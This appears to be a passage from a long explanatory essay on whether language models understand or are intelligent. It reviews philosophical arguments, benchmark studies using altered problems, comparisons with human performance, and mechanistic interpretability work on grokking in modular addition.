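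Block's argument rules out fewer machines than Searle's. He thinks Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could be intelligent, and so could a machine that people had equipped with general methods of learning and solving problems. In his view, the lookup machine isn't intelligent, because it only repeats other people's thinking. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

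The machine would be too large to build. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences per conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Unlike a married bachelor, an unintelligent machine that can respond sensibly is plainly not a contradiction in terms, so "intelligent" can't simply mean "able to respond sensibly".

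That argument works against a definition, but for a real system the size of the list matters a great deal. Even if each of GPT-3's parameters could store a whole conversation, the model would cover only about one possible conversation in 10¹⁴⁸⁹. So a system small enough to exist that can respond sensibly to anything must work out its answers from something far smaller than the list. One could therefore amend the definition to require sensible answers without an explosion in the resources needed. Block points out that this concedes his main claim, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what goes on inside the system.

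Block also describes a loophole. Judges ask only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and real people get bored, misread things and ramble. A program with a fairly small store of conversations might therefore do as well as most people if it also used the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. Good answers to common questions could come largely from lookup, and only questions unlike anything in the store can rule that out.

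The philosopher Tim Maudlin applied Block's lookup machine to current models in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He wrote that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, and Block's example can't show that a system that doesn't work by lookup is unintelligent.

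*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his diagnosis and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block goes further and denies intelligence even to a second machine, which calculates the path of every particle in your body to type what you would have typed. I suspect many readers will disagree with him, because such a simulation would have to reproduce every step of your reasoning in some form.

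### An octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict the replies very well. It then cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other speaker reports an attack by an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

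Bender and Koller define "meaning" as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on expressions can't work out what speakers intend to communicate with them.

As a prediction about performance, this now looks wrong. Chatbots give sensible advice about bears because they were trained on a great deal of text about them, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction, though. Bender and Koller also allowed that a system could learn some meaning from more than bare text. One of their examples of a system without anything more was a model trained on Java code with no data on what the programs do. Reinforcement learning on code that a computer runs supplies some of what that model lacked.

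The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They argue that models are "haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms, and that the result seems meaningful because readers supply the coherence. We are so used to working out what a speaker has in mind that we do it automatically, even when there is no speaker. They add that a language model's text isn't grounded in any communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind. The claim about intent is largely a matter of definition, but researchers can investigate whether a network contains a model of the world.

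One reply is that much of meaning lies in the relations among concepts, as Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). Prime numbers can't be seen or touched, and understanding the term mostly means knowing how it relates to division, factors and other numbers. A model could learn such relations from text. The reply works less well for words like "red" or "left". Someone who systematically swapped "left" and "right" could keep nearly all the relations among words intact and still turn the wrong way when following directions.

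Neuroscience gives some support to both sides. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) distinguish shallow from deep understanding. The brain's language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog, so they don't seem to check sentences against knowledge of the world. The researchers propose that deep understanding requires passing information to other areas that build models of minds, objects and places. So far there is clear evidence of this only for reasoning about other people's minds. They give GPT-2 as an example of a system with shallow understanding, but note that larger models trained only on text can develop similar specialisations on their own. People often rely on shallow understanding too: "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until they try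 to work out what it means.

### The case for judging by performance

On the functional view, a system understands something if it can do everything that understanding enables people to do. Teachers judge pupils this way. To find out whether a pupil understands carrying in addition, a teacher sets new sums, asks why the 1 moves across, and shows the pupil a wrong answer to see if they find the mistake. If the pupil manages all of this, the teacher concludes that they understand, without examining their brain. Defenders of this view argue that denying that such a system understands means appealing to something that makes no difference to anything it does. Searle replies that how we detect understanding and what it consists of are separate questions. That's fair, but it leaves him with no way to detect understanding in anything not made like us.

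Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, that current language models have general intelligence. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they require breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They don't require a human-like design, nor perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either.

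They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.
- The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields.
- The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve.

They judge that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The conversation result is the least convincing part because, as Block noted, ELIZA fooled people too. The second tier is much harder to pass with tricks.

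They answer objections by asking whether we would apply the same standard to a person. People have false memories, they argue, so invented facts don't disqualify a model. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so intelligence doesn't require a capable body. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they say that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Searle would reject that, since the man in the room could also answer questions about such cases.

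The comparison with people is less even-handed than it looks. Maudlin argues that when a person answers well, our evidence of intelligence includes knowing that they have a human brain and aren't reading from a phone. Similarly, a shopper can recognise a real apple at a glance, but not in a shop known to stock wax ones. This is a good reason to examine the models more closely, but not to conclude that they lack intelligence.

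In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding. He says that only behaviour the mechanism couldn't fully explain would establish general intelligence. But no computer program could pass that test, because its mechanism always explains what it does. A complete account of a mathematician's neurons would also explain her proofs without mentioning understanding, and we wouldn't conclude that she had none.

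The kind of mechanism we know about also matters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the physical system that carries out a computation, the procedure it follows and the problem it solves. Engineers know the hardware and the matrix multiplications, but usually not which procedure a trained network uses to solve a given problem. For example, knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't settle whether its procedure for addition is carrying digits or recalling similar sums.

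### A store of abilities

Krakauer and colleagues also want to look inside the model, but they set a higher standard. Physicists can predict how water flows from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking every molecule. In this sense, a property is emergent when a system has reorganised so that such a shorter description works. An ability in a language model would therefore be emergent only if the network had formed a compressed internal description of its subject that explains how it performs the task.

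A jump in scores doesn't establish emergence. A half-written program may do nothing until the programmer adds the last loop, but its sudden success isn't emergence. The same would be true of an ability that appears only when a model learns the last of the component skills it requires. Emergence is also harder to establish in language models than in physics, because training adjusts every parameter using text that already contains a great deal of human knowledge. A network might mirror that text detail by detail, without any abstraction, and still score well.

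A network's size limits how much of its training text it could store. At roughly four bytes per token, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 1.2 terabytes, and at two bytes per parameter the model takes up 0.35 terabytes. Ordinary file compression can shrink text by that much. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 takes up 0.016 terabytes but was trained on about 60 terabytes of text, nearly 4,000 times its own size, so it can't have kept most of that text word for word. It could have learned general principles or a huge collection of shortcuts, and we can't tell which from its size.

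Krakauer and colleagues argue that even a large set of emergent abilities wouldn't amount to intelligence. They describe intelligence as doing more with less, by finding a few compact ideas and adapting them to new problems by analogy. The inverse square law, for example, applies to gravity, electrostatics and sound. A gifted mathematician may be poor at arithmetic and is very different from a large collection of calculators.

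Krakauer and colleagues also stress how quickly people learn from being told something. In one experiment, monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between symbols by trial and error, and both developed a similar pattern of brain activity. In people, verbal instruction could produce that pattern within minutes. They say that nobody has shown this kind of change in a language model. Models follow new instructions in a prompt immediately, which looks similar from outside, but the effect lasts only while the text stays in the input.

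Chen's team reject learning efficiency as a criterion for intelligence, pointing out that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The dispute is partly about the word "intelligence", but efficiency also matters in practice. Someone who can learn from a few examples can cope with a situation that has produced only a few, while a system that needs millions can't, however well it performs elsewhere.

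### Chess masters match patterns too

Critics often say that a model is "only matching patterns", as if experts did something else. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood at random, the master did no better than the beginner. (There were only three players, and later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards.)

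Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw familiar groups of pieces and remembered each group as a single item. Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these patterns. Many of them bring a suitable move to mind, which is how a strong player can often find a good move in seconds. Simon later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

Relying on learned patterns doesn't show that a model lacks expertise. Neither does doing worse on unfamiliar material, since the chess master's memory failed on random boards even though the master understood chess. But recognition is only part of what a master does. In an unfamiliar position, the master can also slow down, work out what follows from each move, and notice that a promising one loses a piece. An imitation of expertise would recognize patterns without making these checks. To tell the two apart,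 researchers need problems on which the familiar response is wrong, along with human experts' results on the same problems.

### What would count as evidence

The accounts above ask for different things, which is one reason why the same result can convince one person and leave another unmoved. For three-digit addition, the evidence would be:

| Criterion | What it would look like for addition | Who asks for it |
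|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Correct answers to longer sums, or sums in an unfamiliar notation | Chen's team; Krakauer and colleagues |
| A compact internal model | One carrying procedure in the network, which it uses for sums of any length | Krakauer and colleagues |
| Explanation | A correct reason for each step, and the ability to find the mistake in a wrong sum | Defenders of the functional view |
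| Grounding | Connecting "563" with 563 actual objects | Bender and Koller |
| Experience, or the brain's causal powers | No agreed test | Searle, for causal powers |

Transfer is the easiest to test, but a success counts only if the test rules out simpler explanations. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. It was reacting to small movements that questioners made when it reached the right number, and it failed when they didn't know the answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with animals and babies, whose abilities also can't be established by asking them.

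Explanation is more ambiguous. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) separates justifying an answer from tracing the mechanism that produced it. Models can't trace the mechanism, but neither can people, who have no access to their own neurons. A correct justification can have little to do with how the answer came about. For example, a model might perfectly describe how to carry digits in addition but get its answers some other way. Its explanation is better evidence of understanding if the model can also use it, for instance to correct someone else's sum.

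Experience differs from the other criteria because researchers have not agreed on any score or internal measurement that would reveal it. A model's statements about itself are little help, because a model trained on people's descriptions of pain will write convincingly about pain whether or not it feels any. Lin warns against treating fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires, and the same caution applies to feelings.

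## Tests with altered problems

A model that answers a familiar question correctly may have memorised the answer, so researchers who want to test for transfer change the question. If the model has learned the principle behind a task, a change that leaves the principle intact should barely affect its score. If it has learned only what usually follows questions of that kind, its score should fall. Different changes test for different shortcuts:

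| Change | Example | What a wrong answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 348 + 216 | The model had memorised 348 + 215 |
| A new rule | 348 + 215 in base 9, which is 564 | It can carry only in base 10 |
| A useless detail | 348 apples plus 215 apples, ten of them small | It chooses operations by the words and numbers it sees |
| No change | 348 + 215, asked 20 times | It can add, but not reliably |

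An altered problem may also be ambiguous or harder than the original, in which case a lower score is weak evidence that the model relied on memory. Success is weak evidence of understanding if the "new" version is common on the web, because the model may have seen it in training. Most of the well-known results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they do not show what current models can do, though the test designs are still useful.

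### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) paired 11 ordinary tasks with versions in which one assumption had changed. In arithmetic, they changed the base. Their example is 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where "10" stands for nine. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again.

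GPT-4, working step by step on two-digit sums, got these percentages right:

| Base | No examples | 16 solved examples | Naming the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

The last column is a check that the model understood the instruction. The model was asked, for example, for the number after 28 in base 9, which is 30. GPT-4 usually answered correctly, so misreading the question explains only a small part of its failure at addition.

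Accuracy fell similarly on other tasks. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the prompt said that lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0. It judged whether chess openings were legal with 88% accuracy, but when the knights and bishops had swapped places, its accuracy was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 99% to 83%, when the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

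Wu and colleagues conclude that reciting and reasoning coexist. Of the altered bases, GPT-4 did best in 8 and 16, which programmers use, and this looks like an effect of familiarity. But most altered scores were above chance, and models that did well on the ordinary tasks tended to do well on the altered ones. The scores with solved examples also support a mixed conclusion. Sixteen solved sums can prompt a model to use a procedure it has already learned, but they could hardly teach carrying to a model that had never learned it, so GPT-4 must have had most of what it needed for base 9 and failed to use it.

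Later models do better. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a related test of number bases in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025). But a correct answer does not show which method a model used. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the addition prompt, and its sample answers to 66 + 50 in base 7 reach 146 by two methods. One carries in base 7, while the other converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them in base 10 and converts 83 back. The second method is valid, but it avoids the unfamiliar procedure that the test was meant to require.

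Newer papers also repeat old results. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes models as relying on superficial patterns for basic arithmetic, but the studies it cites as evidence are from 2024.

### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 12 takes the same steps as undoing a shift of 13, but 13 is an internet convention and appears online over 100 times as often. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models trained to predict text would do better when the task was common and when the correct answer was likely text.

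One test sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4 decoded it when its letters were shifted by 13 places. With a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right lengths, and the rest is fluent but made up.

The second prediction also held. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

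A model can show this pattern even if it has a procedure. Suppose that a shaky decoding step favours a rare word over a common one by 3 to 1, but the common word is ten times as likely in the sentence. Combining the two favours the common word by 10 to 3, which gives the wrong answer if the message contained the rare one. People rely on likely words in the same way when they read bad handwriting. Nobody could guess an unlikely string of words from its shape, so GPT-4 must have done some real decoding to get 13% of them right. It was carrying out a procedure badly and filling the gaps with plausible text.

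In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy's team repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, by having o1 sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. o1 also still did better when the correct answer was likely, with cipher scores ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It used more reasoning tokens for unlikely answers, even on tasks where its accuracy was high.

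### Useless details and decisive ones

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates and made 50 versions of the test by automatically changing the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions, by around 15 points for one small model, and many readers took this as a sign that the models weren't reasoning.

Chance alone would produce that much variation. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 such tests will typically be about 18 points apart. The average scores are better evidence. They fell by several points for some small models, which may have seen the original problems in training, but by only 0.3 points for GPT-4o.

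Ball, Chen and Herley, however, found in *Can We Count on LLMs?* that trivial changes in wording or input could shift GPT-4's accuracy on tasks such as counting and multiplication, and they ran enough trials to rule out chance. A score for one wording is therefore not a reliable measure of performance on the whole task.

The best-known test in the Apple study added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models, including o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview, 32 for GPT-4o and over 65 for the small model Phi-3-mini.

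That is a large effect, and 185 is the sort of error that comes from matching the form of a problem. But word problems usually require every number they give, and pupils learn to expect this too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 primary-school children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked the captain's age. Seventy-six calculated an age from those numbers. We wouldn't say those children couldn't add. They had learned to solve exercises without asking whether the question made sense, which is a real gap in understanding, but a narrower one than being unable to add.

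An altered detail can also change the correct answer. When *Recitation over Reasoning* changed a single phrase in elementary problems, models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could lose 60% of their performance.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar 2023 experiment by Tomer Ullman, which used a test of whether a model can track another person's false belief. In the usual version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so they expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person had been misled. In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared once the prompt stated that the person could see the popcorn through the bag. Changing a single word often tests several abilities at once. Here the model had failed to infer that the person could see inside, so its errors were poor evidence about whether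 it could track beliefs.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Teachers usually assume that a pupil who can define a concept correctly can also apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to recognise, produce and edit examples of each.

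The models defined concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the failure rate was 55% for recognising examples and 40% for producing or editing them. The 55% is on a scale where 100% is the failure rate expected from guessing, so the models still classified nearly three in four examples correctly. In one case, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

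The paper's argument is mainly about exams. A few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so someone who answers the key questions correctly probably understands it. If models fail in other ways, correct answers to the same questions don't show that a model understands the concept. The argument is convincing, especially for definitions, which appear many times in models' training text.

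Most of the models' classifications were right, so the results don't show that they understood nothing about the concepts. It is also uncertain how well people would do, since a student can define a sonnet and still write a bad one. The 55% would be easier to interpret alongside the score of students who had given equally good definitions. Only one of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1, was a reasoning model, the kind that now performs best. A model that checks its rhymes before answering can catch the kind of error made in the poem.

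Models can also succeed at a task without explaining it correctly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune software and explain their choices, then compared the explanations with measurements. In compiler optimisation, where the causes of a program's speed are mostly hidden, success exceeded correct explanation by 31 points. When models adjusted the settings of a machine-learning system, where effects are easier to observe, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, and correct explanation exceeded success by 30 points. The 61-point difference between the two domains has a confidence interval from 33 to 91 points, but two domains can't establish that it arises from how easily causes and effects can be observed. The explanations read equally well in both, so a fluent explanation is a poor guide to whether a model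 can do the task.

### Where long puzzles break down

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

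On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Putting the full algorithm in the prompt barely helped. One model made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but made a mistake within about five moves on a river-crossing puzzle. The researchers suggested that it had seen more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training.

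Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy replied within days, in a comment that began partly as a joke and listed a Claude model as co-author. He made one decisive objection, which is that the study had marked models as failing river-crossing puzzles that cannot be solved. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three.

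Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models wrote one. This shows that they could state the solution compactly, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so they could easily have memorised it.

A replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in July 2025 partly supported both the original study and its critics. Models succeeded on solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. That puzzle takes only 255 moves, so the output limit couldn't fully explain their difficulty.

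Small errors also compound here, as in other long tasks. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model that can't undo mistakes will solve seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. The puzzle therefore tests accurate execution at least as much as reasoning. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves and had small models vote on each one. Their system completed a 20-disk tower, which takes over a million moves, without an error. However, the researchers divided the task themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model would have thought to do so.

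The study's title claimed more than its experiments could support. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) shows this by contrasting the study with the Olympiad gold medals that came a month later. A model, like a person, can lose its place in a sequence of a thousand moves and still construct a difficult proof.

### Elementary questions in November 2026

The most recent test of this kind, from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), is deliberately easy. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill but differ in names, objects or layout. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve reversing text, following a rule for manipulating symbols, or noticing that an event never happened.

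Each model answered every question six times without tools. The five best got 96% to 98% of single answers right. The researchers then calculated the chance that a model would get a whole family right on four attempts at each question, 16 answers in all. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

(ways to choose 4 of the c right answers) / (ways to choose 4 of all 6)

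and the family's score is the product of this number over its four questions. The measure is severe. A model with 23 right answers out of 24 scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%. By this standard the five best models averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong. It nearly always gave either six right answers to a question or none, so its errors came from about a dozen questions that it couldn't do, scattered among families that it could otherwise do. If the errors had been random slips, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. For the 18 models together, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

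Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Only 8% of wrong answers, and less than 1% of all the models' answers, came from answering the familiar version of an altered question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Altered-problem tests were designed to find this error, which still occurs but is no longer the usual reason for failure on simple questions.

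Astra got every problem in a family right 98.3% of the time, and Gemini 4 Carbon 97.5%, in the group most like the tests of 2023, which covers arithmetic, sorting and symbol manipulation. These results depend on written reasoning. With its reasoning effort turned down, Carbon fell to 55.1% on that group, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Longer reasoning helps a model carry out steps but does little if the model has misread the picture.

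Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a panel of earlier models had failed, so the exam's error rates are higher than ordinary use would produce. The four questions in a family may also be less alike than they look. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and hardly ever failed the other three, which suggests that something in it was harder for models even though reviewers saw no difference. Refusals also count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points, although a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

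### How people do on the same questions

Wu and colleagues suspected, without testing it, that people would also do worse in base 9 if they had to hurry but could work out the answers given enough time. Many studies of altered problems don't test people, so readers compare the model with an imagined person who makes no mistakes.

Kelly's team gave each family's original question to four people, who worked at their own pace with pen and paper. They answered 90.8% of the questions kept in the exam correctly, which was below the leading models' scores for single answers. Even this figure overstates their accuracy, which was 80.3% before the team dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved. Three out of four people named a real treaty when the question was about an event that never happened, the same error as answering the familiar version of a riddle instead of the altered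 one.

These people did not answer four versions of a question four times each. If their mistakes were random, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right about 21% of the time. Real mistakes cluster, so the true figure is probably higher, but not necessarily above the models' 86%.

The people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on pictures, and the models did the reverse. This is why model errors look strange to us, as when a system that solves Olympiad problems miscounts a bunch of keys. It also means that a model doesn't necessarily need to be able to answer the questions people find easy before it can answer harder ones.

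Not all human errors are careless. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked people everyday questions, such as where Chicago is if Ali faces the city and then turns right (on Ali's left). When the researchers later repeated questions that people had got wrong, people's first and second answers were moderately consistent. Some had applied the same wrong idea again, while others had slipped.

### Slips and missing rules

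That difference matters more to understanding than the score does. A pupil who occasionally forgets to carry still understands carrying, but one who never carries doesn't, even if most of the sums on the test don't need it. Linguists call this the distinction between competence and performance, and Wu and colleagues apply it to people who struggle with arithmetic in an unfamiliar base. It would be unfair not to apply it to models too.

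The pattern of wrong answers is therefore the useful evidence. Random errors that become rarer when a model writes out its steps or checks its work suggest that it has a procedure but executes it unreliably. Errors that always follow familiar patterns, like the answer of 185 kiwis, suggest that the model is using a different, narrower procedure. A model that fails on the same kind of picture every time may have a problem with perception, which tells us little about its grasp of arithmetic.

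Consistency doesn't prove understanding, because Block's lookup machine could give the same answer every time. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave consistent answers to reworded questions on their values about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so 100% of the time. The ninth, Scout, repeated its answers to identical personality questions about 93% of the time, more often than people did, but gave contradictory answers to questions describing opposite traits in about 21% of cases.

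## What is found inside the networks

A correct answer to a base-9 sum doesn't show whether the model carried in base 9 or converted to base 10 and back. To find out, researchers have to examine the calculation itself. If they have the network's parameters, they can read every number in it, but there are billions of numbers and none are labeled with what they do.

### Probes and interventions

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A common tool for interpreting them is a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation x by a learned weight w and adds a constant b:

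score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Suppose researchers want to know if a model's activations encode the fact that the answer to 348 + 215 is odd. They train a probe on the activations from many sums, some with odd answers and some with even ones, then test it on new sums. A positive score means the probe predicts that the answer is odd.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. The activations might still contain 348 and 215, and a powerful enough probe could compute from them that the sum is odd. So researchers also intervene by changing the activations while the network runs and observing the output. They can switch a component off (ablation), replace its activations with those from another prompt (patching), or turn a signal up or down (steering). If flipping the "odd" signal makes the model answer 564 instead of 563, the model was using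 that signal.

Interventions can mislead too. A drastic change may simply break the network, and a change with no effect may mean that another component did the same job. Experiments are most convincing when researchers predict a particular new output and then observe it.

### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out almost the whole calculation that a small one-layer network uses to add modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71, which is 126, wraps around to 13. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

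The network soon got every training sum right but failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that someone discovered it by forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

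The network had learned to add by rotation. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. The whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to 113. The network then combines the angles for a and b using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the wrapping happens automatically. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c:

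score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network used five frequencies. If they all count equally, which is a slight simplification, three of the candidate answers to 55 + 71 score as follows:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
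| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With only k = 1, the answer 14 would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. Higher frequencies separate neighbouring numbers but give some other numbers almost the same score as the correct answer, such as 21 at k = 14. Only the correct answer scores well at all five frequencies.

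Interventions support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with the formulas they had inferred, which left accuracy unchanged.

### What changed before the sudden rise

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. In one measure, they kept only the five frequencies in the output and checked how well the network did on all the sums. In another, they removed those frequencies and checked how well it did on the training sums, which it should still get right if it has memorised them.

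For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between about 1,400 and 9,400, it relied more and more on rotation, although its ordinary loss barely changed on either old or new sums. It discarded the memorised answers only after that, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, drove the change because it favours one compact method over thousands of stored answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

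This is a worked example of the hidden progress that Barak's team proposed. The measures are less useful for forecasting, because they depend on the five frequencies the finished network used. Nanda and colleagues say they couldn't have predicted when the rise would come.

Later work on similar small networks shows that the choice of analysis tool can affect what researchers find. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks that multiply modulo a prime turn multiplication into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. These networks had seemed to use a messier method involving every frequency at once, but the paper attributes this to a form of analysis suited to addition. Even a correct account of one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural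 Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different circuits for the same sums.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

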